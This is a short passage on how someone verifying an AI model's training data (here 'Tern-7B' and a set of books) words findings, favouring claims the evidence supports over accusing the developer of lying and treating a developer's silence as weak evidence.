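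The verifier should claim no more than the evidence supports. Others can check the statement "Tern-7B behaves as if it had trained on these books." Writing "the developer lied" makes a claim about what the developer knew, and carries a much greater risk of a defamation suit. If the developer doesn't reply, the verifier can report that, but silence is weak evidence of guilt, since lawyers often tell innocent clients to say nothing when a lawsuit is likely.
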